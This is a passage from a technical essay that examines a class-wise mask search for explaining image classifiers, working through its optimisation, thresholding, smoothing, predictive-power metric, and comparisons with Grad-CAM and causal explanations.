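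At update 25 the second pixel's gradient changes sign. Its weight is 1, so its benefit per unit of mask is $1 - f_y$, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.047, below the penalty of 0.05. The pixel's mask value then drops to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. At 0.94 the target probability is slightly below 0.95, so the benefit is slightly above 0.05 and the next step raises the value back to 0.96. It then alternates between 0.94 and 0.96, because steps of fixed size cannot land on the minimum at 0.944. The first pixel stays at 1 because its benefit is three times as large, well above the penalty.

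So the second pixel stops short of 1 because the first alone would bring the target probability to 0.88, and the second adds only the remaining 0.07. Its final value measures what it adds to the other pixels in the mask, and would be different if those pixels were different. The output of a deep network levels off in a similar way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes how the output for the correct class rises quickly as a photograph fades in from the baseline and then hardly changes, even though the network may depend heavily on pixels that are still getting stronger.

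Ordinary gradient descent would reach the same minimum here, but the pixels would move at very different speeds. With a step size that also moved the first pixel by 0.02 at the start, the irrelevant fourth pixel would need 725 updates to reach 0 instead of 25.

### What the sign discards

The worked example has one clean image, so the gradient never varies by chance. In a real search, each batch of four images gives a different gradient, and steps that use only its sign can move the mask the wrong way on average. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, give a simple case in which the gradient is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest of the time. The average gradient is 0.25, so the value should fall. Ordinary SGD does lower it on average, but sign steps raise it three times out of four, and the loss goes up.

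A pixel's small effect on three quarters of the batches could therefore outweigh a large opposite effect on the rest, so the pattern could keep a pixel that does great harm on a quarter of the batches or lose one that is decisive on a quarter of them. The algorithm adds up the four losses in a batch before it takes the sign, so the sizes of the effects still count within a batch, but across batches the result resembles a majority vote. This is a reasonable rule for finding a pattern that works on many different clean images, but it differs from the one in the formula, and the final mask need not minimise the stated loss even approximately.

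The problem can also arise without any randomness. Karimireddy and colleagues construct a loss with two variables, $\epsilon|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 - x_2|$ with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, which is lowest when both are 0. Starting from (1, 1), every sign step raises one variable and lowers the other by the same amount, so their sum stays at 2 whatever the step sizes. This happens because the function has creases, where the gradient jumps. Yu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *StoSignSGD* that modern networks have many such creases, because they use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling, which passes on only the largest number in a group. ResNet-50 uses both ReLU units and max-pooling.

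To fix this, Yu and colleagues add random noise to each gradient before taking its sign. The noise for each coordinate can be as large as the largest gradient seen there so far, so a big gradient nearly always keeps its sign and a small one often flips. In the example from Karimireddy and colleagues, a gradient of 4 would always lower the value, while a gradient of −1 would raise it with probability 5/8 and lower it with probability 3/8. On average the value then falls, as it should. This method beat plain sign steps when Yu and colleagues used it to train language models, and it would be easy to add to a mask search. It also would not bring back the grey haze, because a pixel whose gradient is always just the penalty has never had a larger one, so it would still move by the full step.

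### Why the result depends on the search

The four-pixel problem is convex, so any sensible method reaches the same minimum loss. A deep network's loss has many local minima, and an example with two pixels shows why. Suppose the score is $6 m_1 m_2 - 2$, so that each pixel helps only if the other is present, as might happen with the two halves of a shape. The penalty adds 0.1 to each gradient. At an empty mask, raising one value alone does nothing for the target, so the penalty holds both at 0 and the loss stays at 2.13. With both values at 1, the loss is 0.22. A search that starts from an empty mask never reaches this better solution, but one that starts at 0.5 does, because each pixel is already half visible when the first gradient is computed. With a thousand pixels or more, starting every pixel at 0.5 still makes it possible to find pixels that help only in combination, but some combinations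 will be easier to find than others.

Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, found that Fong and Vedaldi's mask search sometimes got stuck in a poor solution for this reason and usually needed hundreds of steps. The main version of that search looked for the smallest area whose removal makes the classifier lose the class. Without a penalty, the best mask is known in advance, because removing everything certainly achieves that. Qi and colleagues averaged the gradient over a series of masks leading towards this known solution, and usually needed only 10 to 20 steps. They could not prove that the method converges, and it still stopped at a local minimum in some cases. The same idea might suit the class-wise search when the canvas shows the target class, since a mask of 1 everywhere is then the known solution. With a white canvas, there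 is usually no such solution.

The strength of the pattern found on a canvas is therefore only a lower limit on what is possible for that canvas. Zhao and colleagues start every search from the same mask, but changing the canvas also changes which local minimum the search reaches, so some of the difference in pattern strength between canvases may come from luck in the search rather than from the canvases themselves. Repeating the search on one canvas with the clean images in a different order would help separate the two.

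Even a perfect optimiser may find a mask that exploits a quirk of the network, because such a mask may have the lowest loss. Fong and Vedaldi saw this when they looked for the parts of a photograph whose removal would change the prediction. One mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp artefacts in the sky but left the pole in the picture untouched. They shifted the image slightly at random during the search, so that a solution could not depend on exact alignment. They also optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, which they enlarged, and penalised abrupt changes. In the class-wise search, the variety of clean images plays a role similar to the random shifts, but every pixel has its own mask value, and the loss above does not discourage scattered, isolated dots.

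## From a soft mask to a small pattern

When the search stops, each mask value can still be anywhere between 0 and 1, but in a finished pattern each pixel is either present or absent. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the largest mask values to 1 and all the others to 0. Multiplying the canvas by this hard mask gives the class-wise pattern.

### Choosing the cut-off

The threshold, which they call $\gamma$, has no fixed value. For each mask they pick the $\gamma$ that leaves the pattern size they want, usually 5% of the image. The same percentage means very different numbers of pixels on the two datasets:

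| Pattern size | Pixels at 32 by 32 (CIFAR-10) | Pixels at 224 by 224 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 502 |
| 5% | 51 | 2,509 |
| 10% | 102 | 5,018 |

A 5% pattern has 51 pixels on CIFAR-10, enough to fill a square of about 7 by 7, and 2,509 on ImageNet, enough for a square of about 50 by 50. The ImageNet pattern has nearly two and a half times as many pixels as an entire CIFAR-10 picture, so it has room for a small recognisable image of an object, while the CIFAR-10 pattern has room for little more than a rough outline.

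A lower threshold keeps more pixels and shows more detail, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it may also make the pattern overfit to the canvas by including details that matter only in that one picture.

The ranking behind the cut-off is coarse, because the search moves mask values in steps of 0.02 and each can take only 51 different values. If 80 pixels of a CIFAR-10 mask finish at exactly 1, no threshold can select just the 51 pixels needed for a 5% pattern, and the algorithm as written has no rule for breaking ties. Such ties could easily occur for a class like "frog", for which a 5% pattern seems too small to minimise the loss. A program might then choose among the tied pixels by their position in the grid, which is unrelated to the class.

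The final values also depend heavily on the last few batches. A pixel that stays at 1 for most of the search and then falls over the last ten updates ends at 0.8, below a pixel that has just reached 1. Averaging each value over the last pass through the clean images would give a steadier ranking and break most of the ties.

### What the cut-off changes

The search optimises the soft mask, but Zhao and colleagues measure predictive power with the hard one. How much this matters depends on how far the soft mask's values are from 0 and 1.

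The four-pixel example ended with mask values of 1, about 0.94, 0 and 0. Keeping the top two pixels leaves the target probability at 0.95, and keeping only the first lowers it to 0.88. A third pixel would have to come from the two tied at 0. One of them has no effect, and the other would lower the probability to 0.73. A size fixed in advance can therefore be too large as well as too small.

That mask was already almost hard, but the optimisation gives a grey one for a ten-pixel image and a logistic classifier that adds up the ten brightness values and subtracts 2. The canvas is white, the clean image is black and $\alpha$ is 0.2, as before. All ten pixels have the same gradient, so their mask values move together. They rise from 0.5 and then alternate between 0.58 and 0.60, where the target probability is 0.98.

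| Mask | Sum of mask values | Target probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pixels at 0.6 | 6 | 0.98 |
| Six pixels at 1 | 6 | 0.98 |
| Five pixels at 1 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Two pixels at 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The first two masks have the same loss because the L1 penalty depends only on the sum of the mask values, so the search may return the soft one. Keeping only two of its pixels then removes most of the effect. Its ten values are all equal, so they can't be used to choose which two to keep. The choice doesn't matter here because the pixels are interchangeable, but in a real network some combinations would work much better than others.

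Two experiments on single images suggest that hardening a mask often does little damage. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks, applied a series of thresholds, and used the resulting hard masks to remove regions from 5,000 ImageNet images. The score for the original class still fell quickly as the removed area grew, whether they filled that area with a constant colour, noise or blur. Their masks were already smooth, so a threshold mostly moved the edge of a masked region. But a class-wise mask has a separate value for every pixel, and a threshold can delete many faint pixels that affect the classifier only in combination.

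Huang and colleagues used a low threshold of 0.05 on masks for images with backdoor triggers. For eight attacks whose triggers covered the whole image, this left about 40% of the image. When they poisoned the training images with the reduced triggers rather than the full ones, the attacks succeeded about as often as before. A threshold of 0.05 keeps nearly everything that the search kept, so this is a much gentler test than cutting a mask to 5% of the image. It also lets the size of the pattern vary from image to image, which would make classes hard to compare.

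Zhao and colleagues report predictive power only for hard patterns, so their figures do not depend on any half-transparent pixels. Because of the gap, though, a search aimed directly at hard patterns might have found a stronger set of 51 pixels.

### Half-transparent images

A soft mask also gives the classifier a kind of image it was probably never trained on. Sagemüller and Verdier discuss this problem in *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022), whose method explains a prediction by gradually replacing parts of a photograph. They compare it to blending a person at half strength into a picture of a hallway. A human viewer would see something more like a ghost than a person who is 50% present. A classifier may likewise assign a half-blended image to a class unrelated to either picture.

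The training photographs contain solid objects that hide whatever is behind them. Ordinary training doesn't include blends of two images, so the network's gradient on a blend may be a poor guide to the effect of a solid pattern. A training technique called mixup does use such blends, and they should be less of a problem for a network trained that way. The problem is worst at the start of the class-wise search, when many pixels also begin moving towards 0 or 1.

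Sagemüller and Verdier respond by sharpening the mask during the search. After the gradient steps, they move every value $\varphi$ slightly away from 0.5:

$$\varphi \leftarrow \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\tanh\big((2\varphi - 1)\,\zeta\big)}{\tanh \zeta} + 1\right)$$

The constant $\zeta$ sets the strength of the sharpening. At 0.8, a value used in their tests, one application turns 0.6 into 0.62 and 0.9 into 0.93, and repeated applications bring both close to 1. It is unclear whether sharpening improves the explanations. They checked how often the strongest point of a map fell on the right object in 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. One version of their method succeeded 40.6% of the time with sharpening and 46.2% without it. However, this check only tests location, so it cannot show whether sharpening prevented misleading blends.

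Hard masks also produce unnatural images. Fifty-one solid pixels scattered over a photograph create sharp edges that no camera would record, and a classifier may respond to those edges. The cut-off removes the ghosts, but the resulting image may be just as far from the training data.

### Smoothing the mask

The usual remedy for scattered pixels is a total-variation term, which penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. Zhao and colleagues tried a version of their search that adds this term to the loss:

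$$\frac{\beta}{n}\lVert \nabla m \rVert_2^2$$

The $\beta$ term sums the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. On a CIFAR-10 image, 49 isolated pixels with a mask value of 1 each differ from four neighbours, so the sum is 196. If the same pixels form a 7-by-7 block, only the 28 pairs along its border differ, so the sum is 28. With $\beta$ at 1, the scattered pixels add 0.19 to the loss and the block adds 0.03. The L1 penalty is about 0.01 in both cases. The block would therefore have the lower loss even if its target probability were about 15% lower.

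The mean predictive power of 5% patterns fell as the smoothing became stronger:

| Dataset | No smoothing | $\beta$ = 0.2 | $\beta$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.609 | 0.580 | 0.302 |
| ImageNet | 0.623 | 0.597 | 0.272 |

The difference between the first two columns, which is the apparent effect of mild smoothing, is too small to mean much. Zhao and colleagues also give class-by-class results for unsmoothed 5% patterns, which average 0.591 on CIFAR-10 and 0.701 on ImageNet. The ImageNet average differs from the table's figure for the same kind of pattern by three times the apparent effect of mild smoothing. The fall at $\beta$ = 1 is far larger and clearly real.

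They attribute the fall to smoothing removing background noise, meaning scattered pixels outside any visible shape, which they say helps to predict the class. They take the fall as confirmation that background noise plays an important role in neural networks. This may be right, but stronger smoothing would probably reduce predictive power even if the noise had no special role, because any added constraint leaves fewer good masks to choose from and the optimisation now trades some target probability for smoothness.

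Squaring the differences may also widen the gap between the soft and the hard mask. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to the penalty, but four steps of 0.25 add only 0.25 in total. The term therefore favours grey slopes, which the cut-off then turns back into sharp edges. The version of total variation in *SSplain*, the method for retinal images, sums absolute differences instead, so the jump and the slope add the same penalty.

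Strong smoothing can even move a pattern. Sagemüller and Verdier show a dog whose heavily smoothed mask shrank to one spot in a corner of the image, with its peak misleadingly in front of the nose. They think this happened because most of the spot's border then lay outside the image, where it wasn't penalised. Similarly, the 7-by-7 block would have 14 penalised border pairs in a corner instead of 28. If the object is in the middle of the canvas, this would pull the mask away from the most useful pixels.

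A direct test would be to paste onto clean images only the pixels that appear in the unsmoothed pattern but not in the smoothed one. If they raised the target probability much more than an equal number of other canvas pixels did, this would support the noise explanation.

Too little smoothing lets the search exploit quirks of the network, and nobody knows in advance how much is enough. Sagemüller and Verdier suggest looking for a cluster of suspiciously high scores as a sign of too little smoothing. In a test with ResNet-50, that cluster disappeared once their smoothing filter reached 5 pixels, and the maps located objects best at 7 pixels. Choosing the strength this way doesn't require marking objects by hand, but for another version of their method it worked only after they suppressed the edges of the masks.

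### Setting the size during the search

Research on single images offers several alternatives to thresholding the mask after optimisation. Some fix the mask's size and others make it binary, but few do both.

Fong and Vedaldi's method uses weighted penalties, so users cannot request a 5% mask directly. The method also failed to produce clear maps for very small objects. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this failure to the L1 and total-variation penalties, which suit objects that are easy to see.

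Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi fix the area instead in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. At each step they sort the mask values in ascending order and compare them with a target list of zeros followed by the required share of ones. For a mask of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 and an area of one half, the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 1 and 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, here 0.22. It pushes the two largest values up and the other two down, so it controls size and hardness together. The penalty has a very large weight, which is doubled twice during the search so that the final mask meets the target almost exactly.

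The method also keeps the mask smooth. Ordinary blurring replaces each value with a local average, which lowers a peak of 1 and makes the mask grey, so the method uses something close to a local maximum instead. This preserves the peak and lets the values around it fall off gradually.

The method's main drawback is computing time. Each mask takes 1,600 steps and covers only one area, so the six areas normally used require 9,600 steps per photograph. In return, the method can find the smallest area that gives the class as high a score as the full image. The method is presented as removing all tunable settings from the problem, but Sagemüller and Verdier count at least five fixed numbers in its examples.

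*SSplain* limits the number of non-zero pixels. It repeatedly makes a copy of the mask that keeps only the largest values, and pulls the mask towards this copy while lowering the classification loss. On retinal images, this limit worked as well as or better than a limit on the sum of the values. The limit doesn't make the mask hard, because the surviving pixels can still be grey. The method also relies on images in which someone has already separated the blood vessels from a black background, so it is less suited to ordinary photographs.

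A Gumbel-sigmoid relaxation makes the mask harder as the search proceeds. Yang, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *MROP*, give each pixel an adjustable number $\ell$, add random noise $g$, and compute the mask value as

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell + g)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ falls from 8 to 0.1 over 100 steps. This raises the mask value from 0.53 to almost exactly 1 if $\ell + g$ is 1, and lowers it from 0.48 to 0.007 if $\ell + g$ is −0.5. The search can therefore try many combinations early and settle on one later.

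With this relaxation, the early masks are still soft. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), which uses the same relaxation to decide which weights to remove from a network, describes this as giving up exact on-or-off samples during the optimisation. The relaxation also doesn't set the mask's size, so Yang and colleagues still need an L1 penalty whose weight they choose by hand. They used their masks to find and repair trigger patches in images sent over a radio link. With a 4-by-4 patch on CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate fell from 99.99% to 0. This is strong evidence that the method can locate a compact planted patch, but a class-wise pattern may consist of scattered pixels that nobody planted.

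Another option is to train a second network that produces the mask. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, do this for a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Their loss sums $m(1 - m)$ over all pixels, where each pixel's term is largest when its mask value $m$ is 0.5 and zero when $m$ is 0 or 1. They also round the mask before applying it to the image, and compute the gradient as if they hadn't rounded it. The classifier therefore always receives images with a hard mask applied, but the gradient is only an approximation.

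Some of the masks are very small. One kept about 5% of a dog photograph, and another kept about 2% of a picture of an otter, mainly parts of its face and fur. But Suhail and colleagues present only selected examples, and the size of the mask depends strongly on the weights in the loss. In one series, lowering the weights expanded the mask from a small part of a dog to the entire animal.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, object to the L1 penalty because dimming the whole mask can satisfy it, as in the ten-pixel example. They instead train their mask network to match a target distribution of pixel values, with most near 0 or 1 and a mean of 0.29. A mask with 0.29 at every pixel has the right mean but no spread, so it incurs a heavy penalty.

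The target does not guarantee the size, because it is only one of five terms in the loss. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, the average mask value was about 0.5. The target also does not specify which pixels should be near 0. In ultrasound scans, the black background could account for most of the low values, and the network often kept the central part of the scan.

A larger drawback is that Formby and colleagues train the classifier together with the mask network, so their masks cannot explain a classifier that already exists. Their classifier was also less accurate on masked images than an ordinary network was on full images, with 67.0% against 75.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, and 68.0% against 70.2% on ImageNet.

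For the class-wise search, the fixed-area penalty looks like the most natural replacement for the cut-off, since it needs no second network and accepts a target size of 5% directly. It would have to use ordinary gradient steps. If the steps kept only the gradient's sign, such a heavy penalty would alone determine the direction in which almost every pixel changed, and would preserve whichever ranking came first. The penalty would also require a separate search for each pattern size. With five canvases and five sizes, that means 25 searches per class, whereas a cut-off can produce all the sizes from five searches.

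## How strongly a pattern drives predictions

After the cut-off, the search leaves one hard pattern of a chosen size for each target class. Zhao and colleagues measure its strength by its predictive power. If $r$ is the success rate, the share of pasted clean images that the classifier assigns to the target class, and $a$ is its accuracy on real images of that class, then

$$\text{predictive power} = \frac{r}{a}$$

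On CIFAR-10, the 5% pattern for "airplane" has a predictive power of 0.745, and the network recognises 95.3% of real airplanes. The success rate is therefore 0.745 × 0.953, or 0.71. The network classifies about 71 of every 100 pictures of other classes, such as frogs and trucks, as "airplane" when 51 of their pixels are replaced with pixels from the canvas.

### Scores above 1

On CIFAR-10 the network's accuracy exceeds 0.9 for every class except "cat", so predictive power and success rate are nearly the same. On ImageNet they can differ widely. The highest predictive power there is 2.654, for the 10% pattern for "chain". The network recognises only 26% of real chain photographs, so the pattern's success rate is 2.654 × 0.26, or about 0.69. The pattern for "rose hip" works more often, on 86% of clean images, but the network recognises 92% of real rose hips, so its predictive power is 0.935,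 about a third of that for "chain".

The score compares selected pixels from an easy photograph with an average over easy and hard ones. The canvas is a photograph that the classifier recognises with high confidence, while the accuracy covers every test photograph of the class. A score above 1 therefore does not mean that the pattern is more typical of chains than a real chain is.

The accuracy is also a rough estimate, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. An accuracy of 26% means 13 correct answers. With 10 correct, the chain pattern would score 3.45, and with 16 it would score 2.16. The success rate hardly varies by chance because it is measured on tens of thousands of pasted images.

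Averaging such ratios gives the most influence to the classes that the network recognises worst. At 10% size, 11 of the 50 ImageNet classes have a predictive power above 1, and the network's average accuracy on them is 45%. Their mean predictive power is 1.57, against 0.76 for the other 39 classes. But their mean success rate is 67%, against 64% for the others, so almost the whole difference in predictive power comes from dividing by accuracy.

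### Results by pattern size

Zhao and colleagues report mean predictive power at five sizes for ResNet-50s trained in the ordinary way. Multiplying each class's score by its accuracy and averaging the results gives the mean success rates:

| Pattern size | CIFAR-10 predictive power | CIFAR-10 success rate | ImageNet predictive power | ImageNet success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.028 | 3% | 0.000 | 0% |
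| 2% | 0.113 | 11% | 0.056 | 4% |
| 3% | 0.258 | 24% | 0.322 | 23% |
| 5% | 0.591 | 56% | 0.701 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.875 | 83% | 0.936 | 65% |

The published ImageNet value for "vending machine" at 5% size, 0.050, is almost certainly a misprint. The values for the same class are 0.076 at 3% and 0.674 at 10%, and the published mean of 0.701 is correct only if the 5% value is 0.500. The table above uses 0.500.

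Zhao and colleagues describe the ImageNet patterns as more predictive than CIFAR-10 patterns of the same relative size, and attribute this to the greater variety of ImageNet pictures. But at sizes of 5% and 10%, the CIFAR-10 patterns have higher success rates. The lower accuracy on real ImageNet images is enough to produce ImageNet's apparent lead. Success rates aren't directly comparable across the datasets either, because an ImageNet pattern's class has to outscore 999 others and a CIFAR-10 pattern's class only nine.

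The division causes a similar problem when Zhao and colleagues compare their patterns with universal adversarial perturbations, because they report the plain success rate for the perturbations. On ImageNet, this makes the patterns look stronger than they are.

Pattern size strongly affects predictions on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, increasing the size from 20 pixels to 51 raises the mean success rate from 11% to 56%. On ImageNet, none of the 50 classes has a 1% pattern with a score above zero, although such a pattern has 502 pixels. Zhao and colleagues conclude that patterns this small are not predictive unless the model contains a backdoor. However, a search limited to 502 pixels from the start might find a stronger pattern than the cut-off leaves.

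Patterns with more pixels usually drive predictions more strongly, but for "leopard", "lifeboat" and "sax", the 10% pattern is weaker than the 5% one. If both come from the same mask, the larger pattern contains every pixel of the smaller one, so the additional canvas pixels must have made the target class less likely on some images.

Classes also differ more than the means suggest. At 5% size, the standard deviation of predictive power is 0.107 on CIFAR-10 and 0.347 on ImageNet. Part of the ImageNet figure comes from a few classes with low accuracy, but the success rates vary widely too, from 13% to 72%. The classes "ant" and "spaghetti squash" make a useful comparison because the network recognises real examples about equally well, at 76% and 82%:

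| Pattern size | Success rate for "ant" | Success rate for "spaghetti squash" |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 59% | 1% |
| 5% | 70% | 13% |
| 10% | 75% | 55% |

The ant pattern achieves most of its effect on the network's predictions with about 1,500 pixels, while the squash pattern needs several times as many. Perhaps the network recognises an ant by its compact outline and a squash by colour or texture over a larger area. The difference could also come from the canvases, since any 5% of the picture would show only a small part of a squash that fills the frame.

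### The test images and the choice of canvas

A pattern should be tested on images that the search did not use, because it might otherwise succeed by fitting peculiarities of the search images. In the main text, Zhao and colleagues describe searching on 20% of the test set and measuring predictive power on the other 80%. In an appendix, they instead describe measuring it on the entire test set, including the images used in the search.

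The overlap would probably matter little. If a pattern worked on 60% of new images and 70% of the search images, testing on both together would give 62%. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of the test set used in the search from 20% to 100%, and the patterns stayed fairly consistent. A finished pattern also has only 51 pixels, which limits how closely it can fit the details of some 1,800 images.

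Even so, at least one description of the test images seems to be wrong. Eight classes appear both in the results described as using all the images and in those described as using only the unseen 80%. All eight scores match to three decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the test images were different.

Zhao and colleagues may also have used test scores to choose the canvas. Keeping the canvas with the lowest loss needs only the search images, but that rule would also have had to pick the canvas with the highest predictive power in all eight of these classes. They also adjusted the weight of the L1 penalty around 0.2 to get the most predictive pattern. If they made these choices by looking at test scores, they selected the patterns and evaluated them on the same images.

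With thousands of clean images, luck could raise the best canvas's score by only about a percentage point. Reporting the best canvas instead of the average has a larger effect. In the five CIFAR-10 classes with results for every canvas, the best canvases average 0.62, while all canvases average 0.49.

The two published ImageNet means for 5% patterns are 0.701 and 0.623. Different canvases for a few low-accuracy classes could also explain much of this gap. Removing the class "chain" alone lowers the higher mean from 0.701 to 0.667.

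### Comparison with Grad-CAM

Zhao and colleagues pasted the regions with the highest Grad-CAM scores onto other images and found that they had low predictive power. Class-wise patterns of the same size, 10% of the image, had an average predictive power of 0.936. The researchers conclude that a heat map for one image may be a poor guide to what the network has learned about the class.

Other results suggest that the regions fail because of the pictures they are pasted onto. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, ranked a photograph's pixels by Grad-CAM score and revealed them in that order on a uniform background until the network gave the label it had given the full photograph. ResNet-50 needed about 2,561 pixels on average, or 5% of the image, which is half the area that Zhao and colleagues pasted.

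On a uniform background nothing competes with the revealed pixels, so even weak evidence can determine the label. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small part of the photograph was enough to keep that label, but with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest probability among 1,000 classes. On a clean photograph of a tram, the same pixels would have to outweigh the evidence for "tram", and they probably could not. Low predictive power therefore shows that the part of the canvas Grad-CAM marked cannot override another object, not that Grad-CAM marked the wrong part. Only the class-wise search optimises for overriding other objects.

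Zhao and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to see which parts of an image most influence the network's prediction after they paste a pattern onto it. When they pasted the "tench" pattern onto various photographs, the area Grad-CAM highlighted shifted strongly to the parts of the pattern with clear shapes. They take this as confirmation that the pattern carries consistent information.

The shift is weak evidence for that. If the map explains the class "tench" and the photograph contained no fish before the paste, the map has little else to highlight. It would highlight a planted trigger in the same way. Grad-CAM is also too coarse to test whether the shapes alone drive the prediction. Each cell of its grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the influence of scattered pixels would be hard to see. Those pixels may well matter, because predictive power was much lower with strong smoothing, which tends to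 remove them.

A more informative comparison would use the same number of randomly chosen canvas pixels, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one. Without it, we cannot tell how much of a pattern's strength comes from the search and how much from covering a twentieth of the picture with bits of a target-class photograph. The poor results for Grad-CAM regions suggest that area alone achieves little, but those regions are mostly compact patches, while a pattern can be scattered over the whole image. Scattered pixels create their own edges and textures, as did the black squares that pushed ResNet-50 towards "maze" and "crossword puzzle". A class like "chain", which has many small repeated parts, might gain from almost any scattered pixels, so each class needs its own random baseline.

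### Sufficient and necessary pixels

A pattern could have a 100% success rate without being necessary for recognising the class. Kelly and Chockler give exact definitions of sufficient and necessary pixels for a single image.

Let $N(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives image $x$, and let $E$ be a set of its pixels. In $x_E$ only the pixels in $E$ are visible, and in $x_{-E}$ only those pixels are hidden. The set $E$ is a sufficient explanation if

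$$N(x_E) = N(x)$$

and no smaller part of $E$ also keeps the label. It is a necessary explanation if

$$N(x_{-E}) \neq N(x)$$

and hiding any smaller part of $E$ would leave the label unchanged. A complete explanation meets both conditions and contains no smaller set that does.

Kelly and Chockler extend sufficiency to many backgrounds by filling the hidden pixels with those of another image, which means pasting $E$ onto that image. The label must stay the same on every background in a chosen set. The test for a class-wise pattern is similar, with clean images as the backgrounds, but the pattern only has to work on a share of them. The cut-off sets the pattern's size, so it may also contain pixels that contribute nothing. The average 5% pattern on CIFAR-10 fails on 44% of clean images, so it is far from sufficient in the strict sense.

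Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use sufficient and complete explanations to edit medical images. They take pixel values from the explanation of an image that the classifier labels as diseased, and move a small area of a "healthy" image towards those values until the classifier changes its label. The edit need not look like a real disease. They argue that an audit of the classifier should expose harmless-looking changes that flip the diagnosis. A class-wise pattern is likewise sufficient for the classifier but not for a human viewer.

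Kelly and Chockler find no natural way to extend necessity to several backgrounds. In the class-wise setting, the classifier does not label a clean picture of a frog "airplane", so hiding pixels cannot remove that label. One can hide the pattern's pixels on the canvas and check whether the classifier still recognises the airplane, but this tests only one picture. The same positions may contain only sky in other airplane photographs.

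Across three networks, the sufficient sets that Kelly and Chockler found with their own ranking method covered about 4% of the image on average. Sets that were both sufficient and necessary, and that also reproduced the confidence for the full photograph, covered about 53%. Some of this gap arises because matching the confidence can require adding pixels just to lower a confidence that is too high. Still, a pattern covering 5% of the image may leave out much of what the network uses on a real photograph.

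Whether a pattern is necessary also depends on the other classes available. When Kelly and Chockler hid the complete explanation for a colobus monkey, which included its muzzle, ResNet-50's prediction changed to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The hidden pixels were necessary for distinguishing the two kinds, but the network still predicted a monkey without them.

### A class with two cues

The distinction matters most when a network can recognise a class in more than one way. Suppose a classifier predicts "teapot" whenever it detects a spout or a handle. Compare it with a stricter classifier that requires both:

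| | Spout or handle | Spout and handle |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient explanations | The spout alone; the handle alone | Both parts together |
| Necessary explanations | Both parts together | The spout alone; the handle alone |
| Complete explanation | Both parts together | Both parts together |

For the first classifier, the class-wise search is likely to return only one of the parts. Suppose the handle covers 3% of the canvas and the penalty weight is 0.2, so including the handle adds 0.006 to the loss. If the spout alone raises the target probability to 0.995, adding the handle can lower the classification loss by at most 0.005, so the total loss is lower without it. The resulting pattern shows only the spout and may have a very high success rate, yet hiding the spout in real teapot photographs would not change the prediction as long as the handle is visible.

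A pattern that shows both parts is also ambiguous. The classifier may require both, or the chosen size may have left room for a part the classifier does not need. The complete explanation does not show which is true either, because it is the same for both classifiers.

Real networks often behave like the first classifier, at least on single images. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) hid all of a photograph except a circular window, which they enlarged until the network gave the original label. They then removed the unnecessary pixels and repeated the search elsewhere in the picture. Of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, 92% had at least two non-overlapping parts that were each enough for ResNet-50 to give the original label. The figure fell to 48% when each part also had to preserve 90% of the original confidence. At that threshold,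 the older patch-based search from *One Explanation is Not Enough* found two or more parts in 30% of the photographs, probably in part because it can only combine squares from a fixed 7-by-7 grid.

Testing whether a classifier needs one part of an image requires hiding that part and leaving everything else visible. Finding two separate parts that are each sufficient for the label does not prove that neither is necessary, because image classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that revealing more of an image can change its label. In one photograph of a ladybug, Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet-50 labelled "ladybug", but revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt.

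A photograph of a tennis player shows why the other cues matter. ResNet-50 labels it "racket", and Chockler and colleagues found three small parts that were each sufficient for this label. Two include some of the racket. The third shows part of the player's shorts and gets the label with slightly higher confidence (0.25, against about 0.23 for the others). If a class-wise search on this canvas returned only racket strings, the pattern would look reassuring, and a researcher could easily miss the role of the shorts.

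Searching the same canvas again, with the mask fixed at zero on the first pattern's pixels, would reveal some of these cases. A second pattern of similar strength would show that the first was only one of several ways to produce the prediction. If the second pattern were weak, a stronger alternative could still exist, because the search may have missed it or the canvas may not contain it. Testing whether a cue such as the spout is necessary for the class would require hiding it wherever it appears in many real photographs, and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from hiding equally large areas elsewhere.

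## What the patterns look like in clean and adversarially trained models

Zhao and colleagues judged what the patterns depict by looking at them, because predictive power measures only how well a pattern works. The 5% patterns from a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 contain outlines related to the target class, though some are quite abstract. The ImageNet patterns are less abstract. For classes such as "acorn", "ant" and "rose hip", they contain more than one object, and many of the objects are away from the centre.

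The researchers conjecture that this happens because objects of the same class appear in different places across the training photographs, so the network may learn several objects at various positions.

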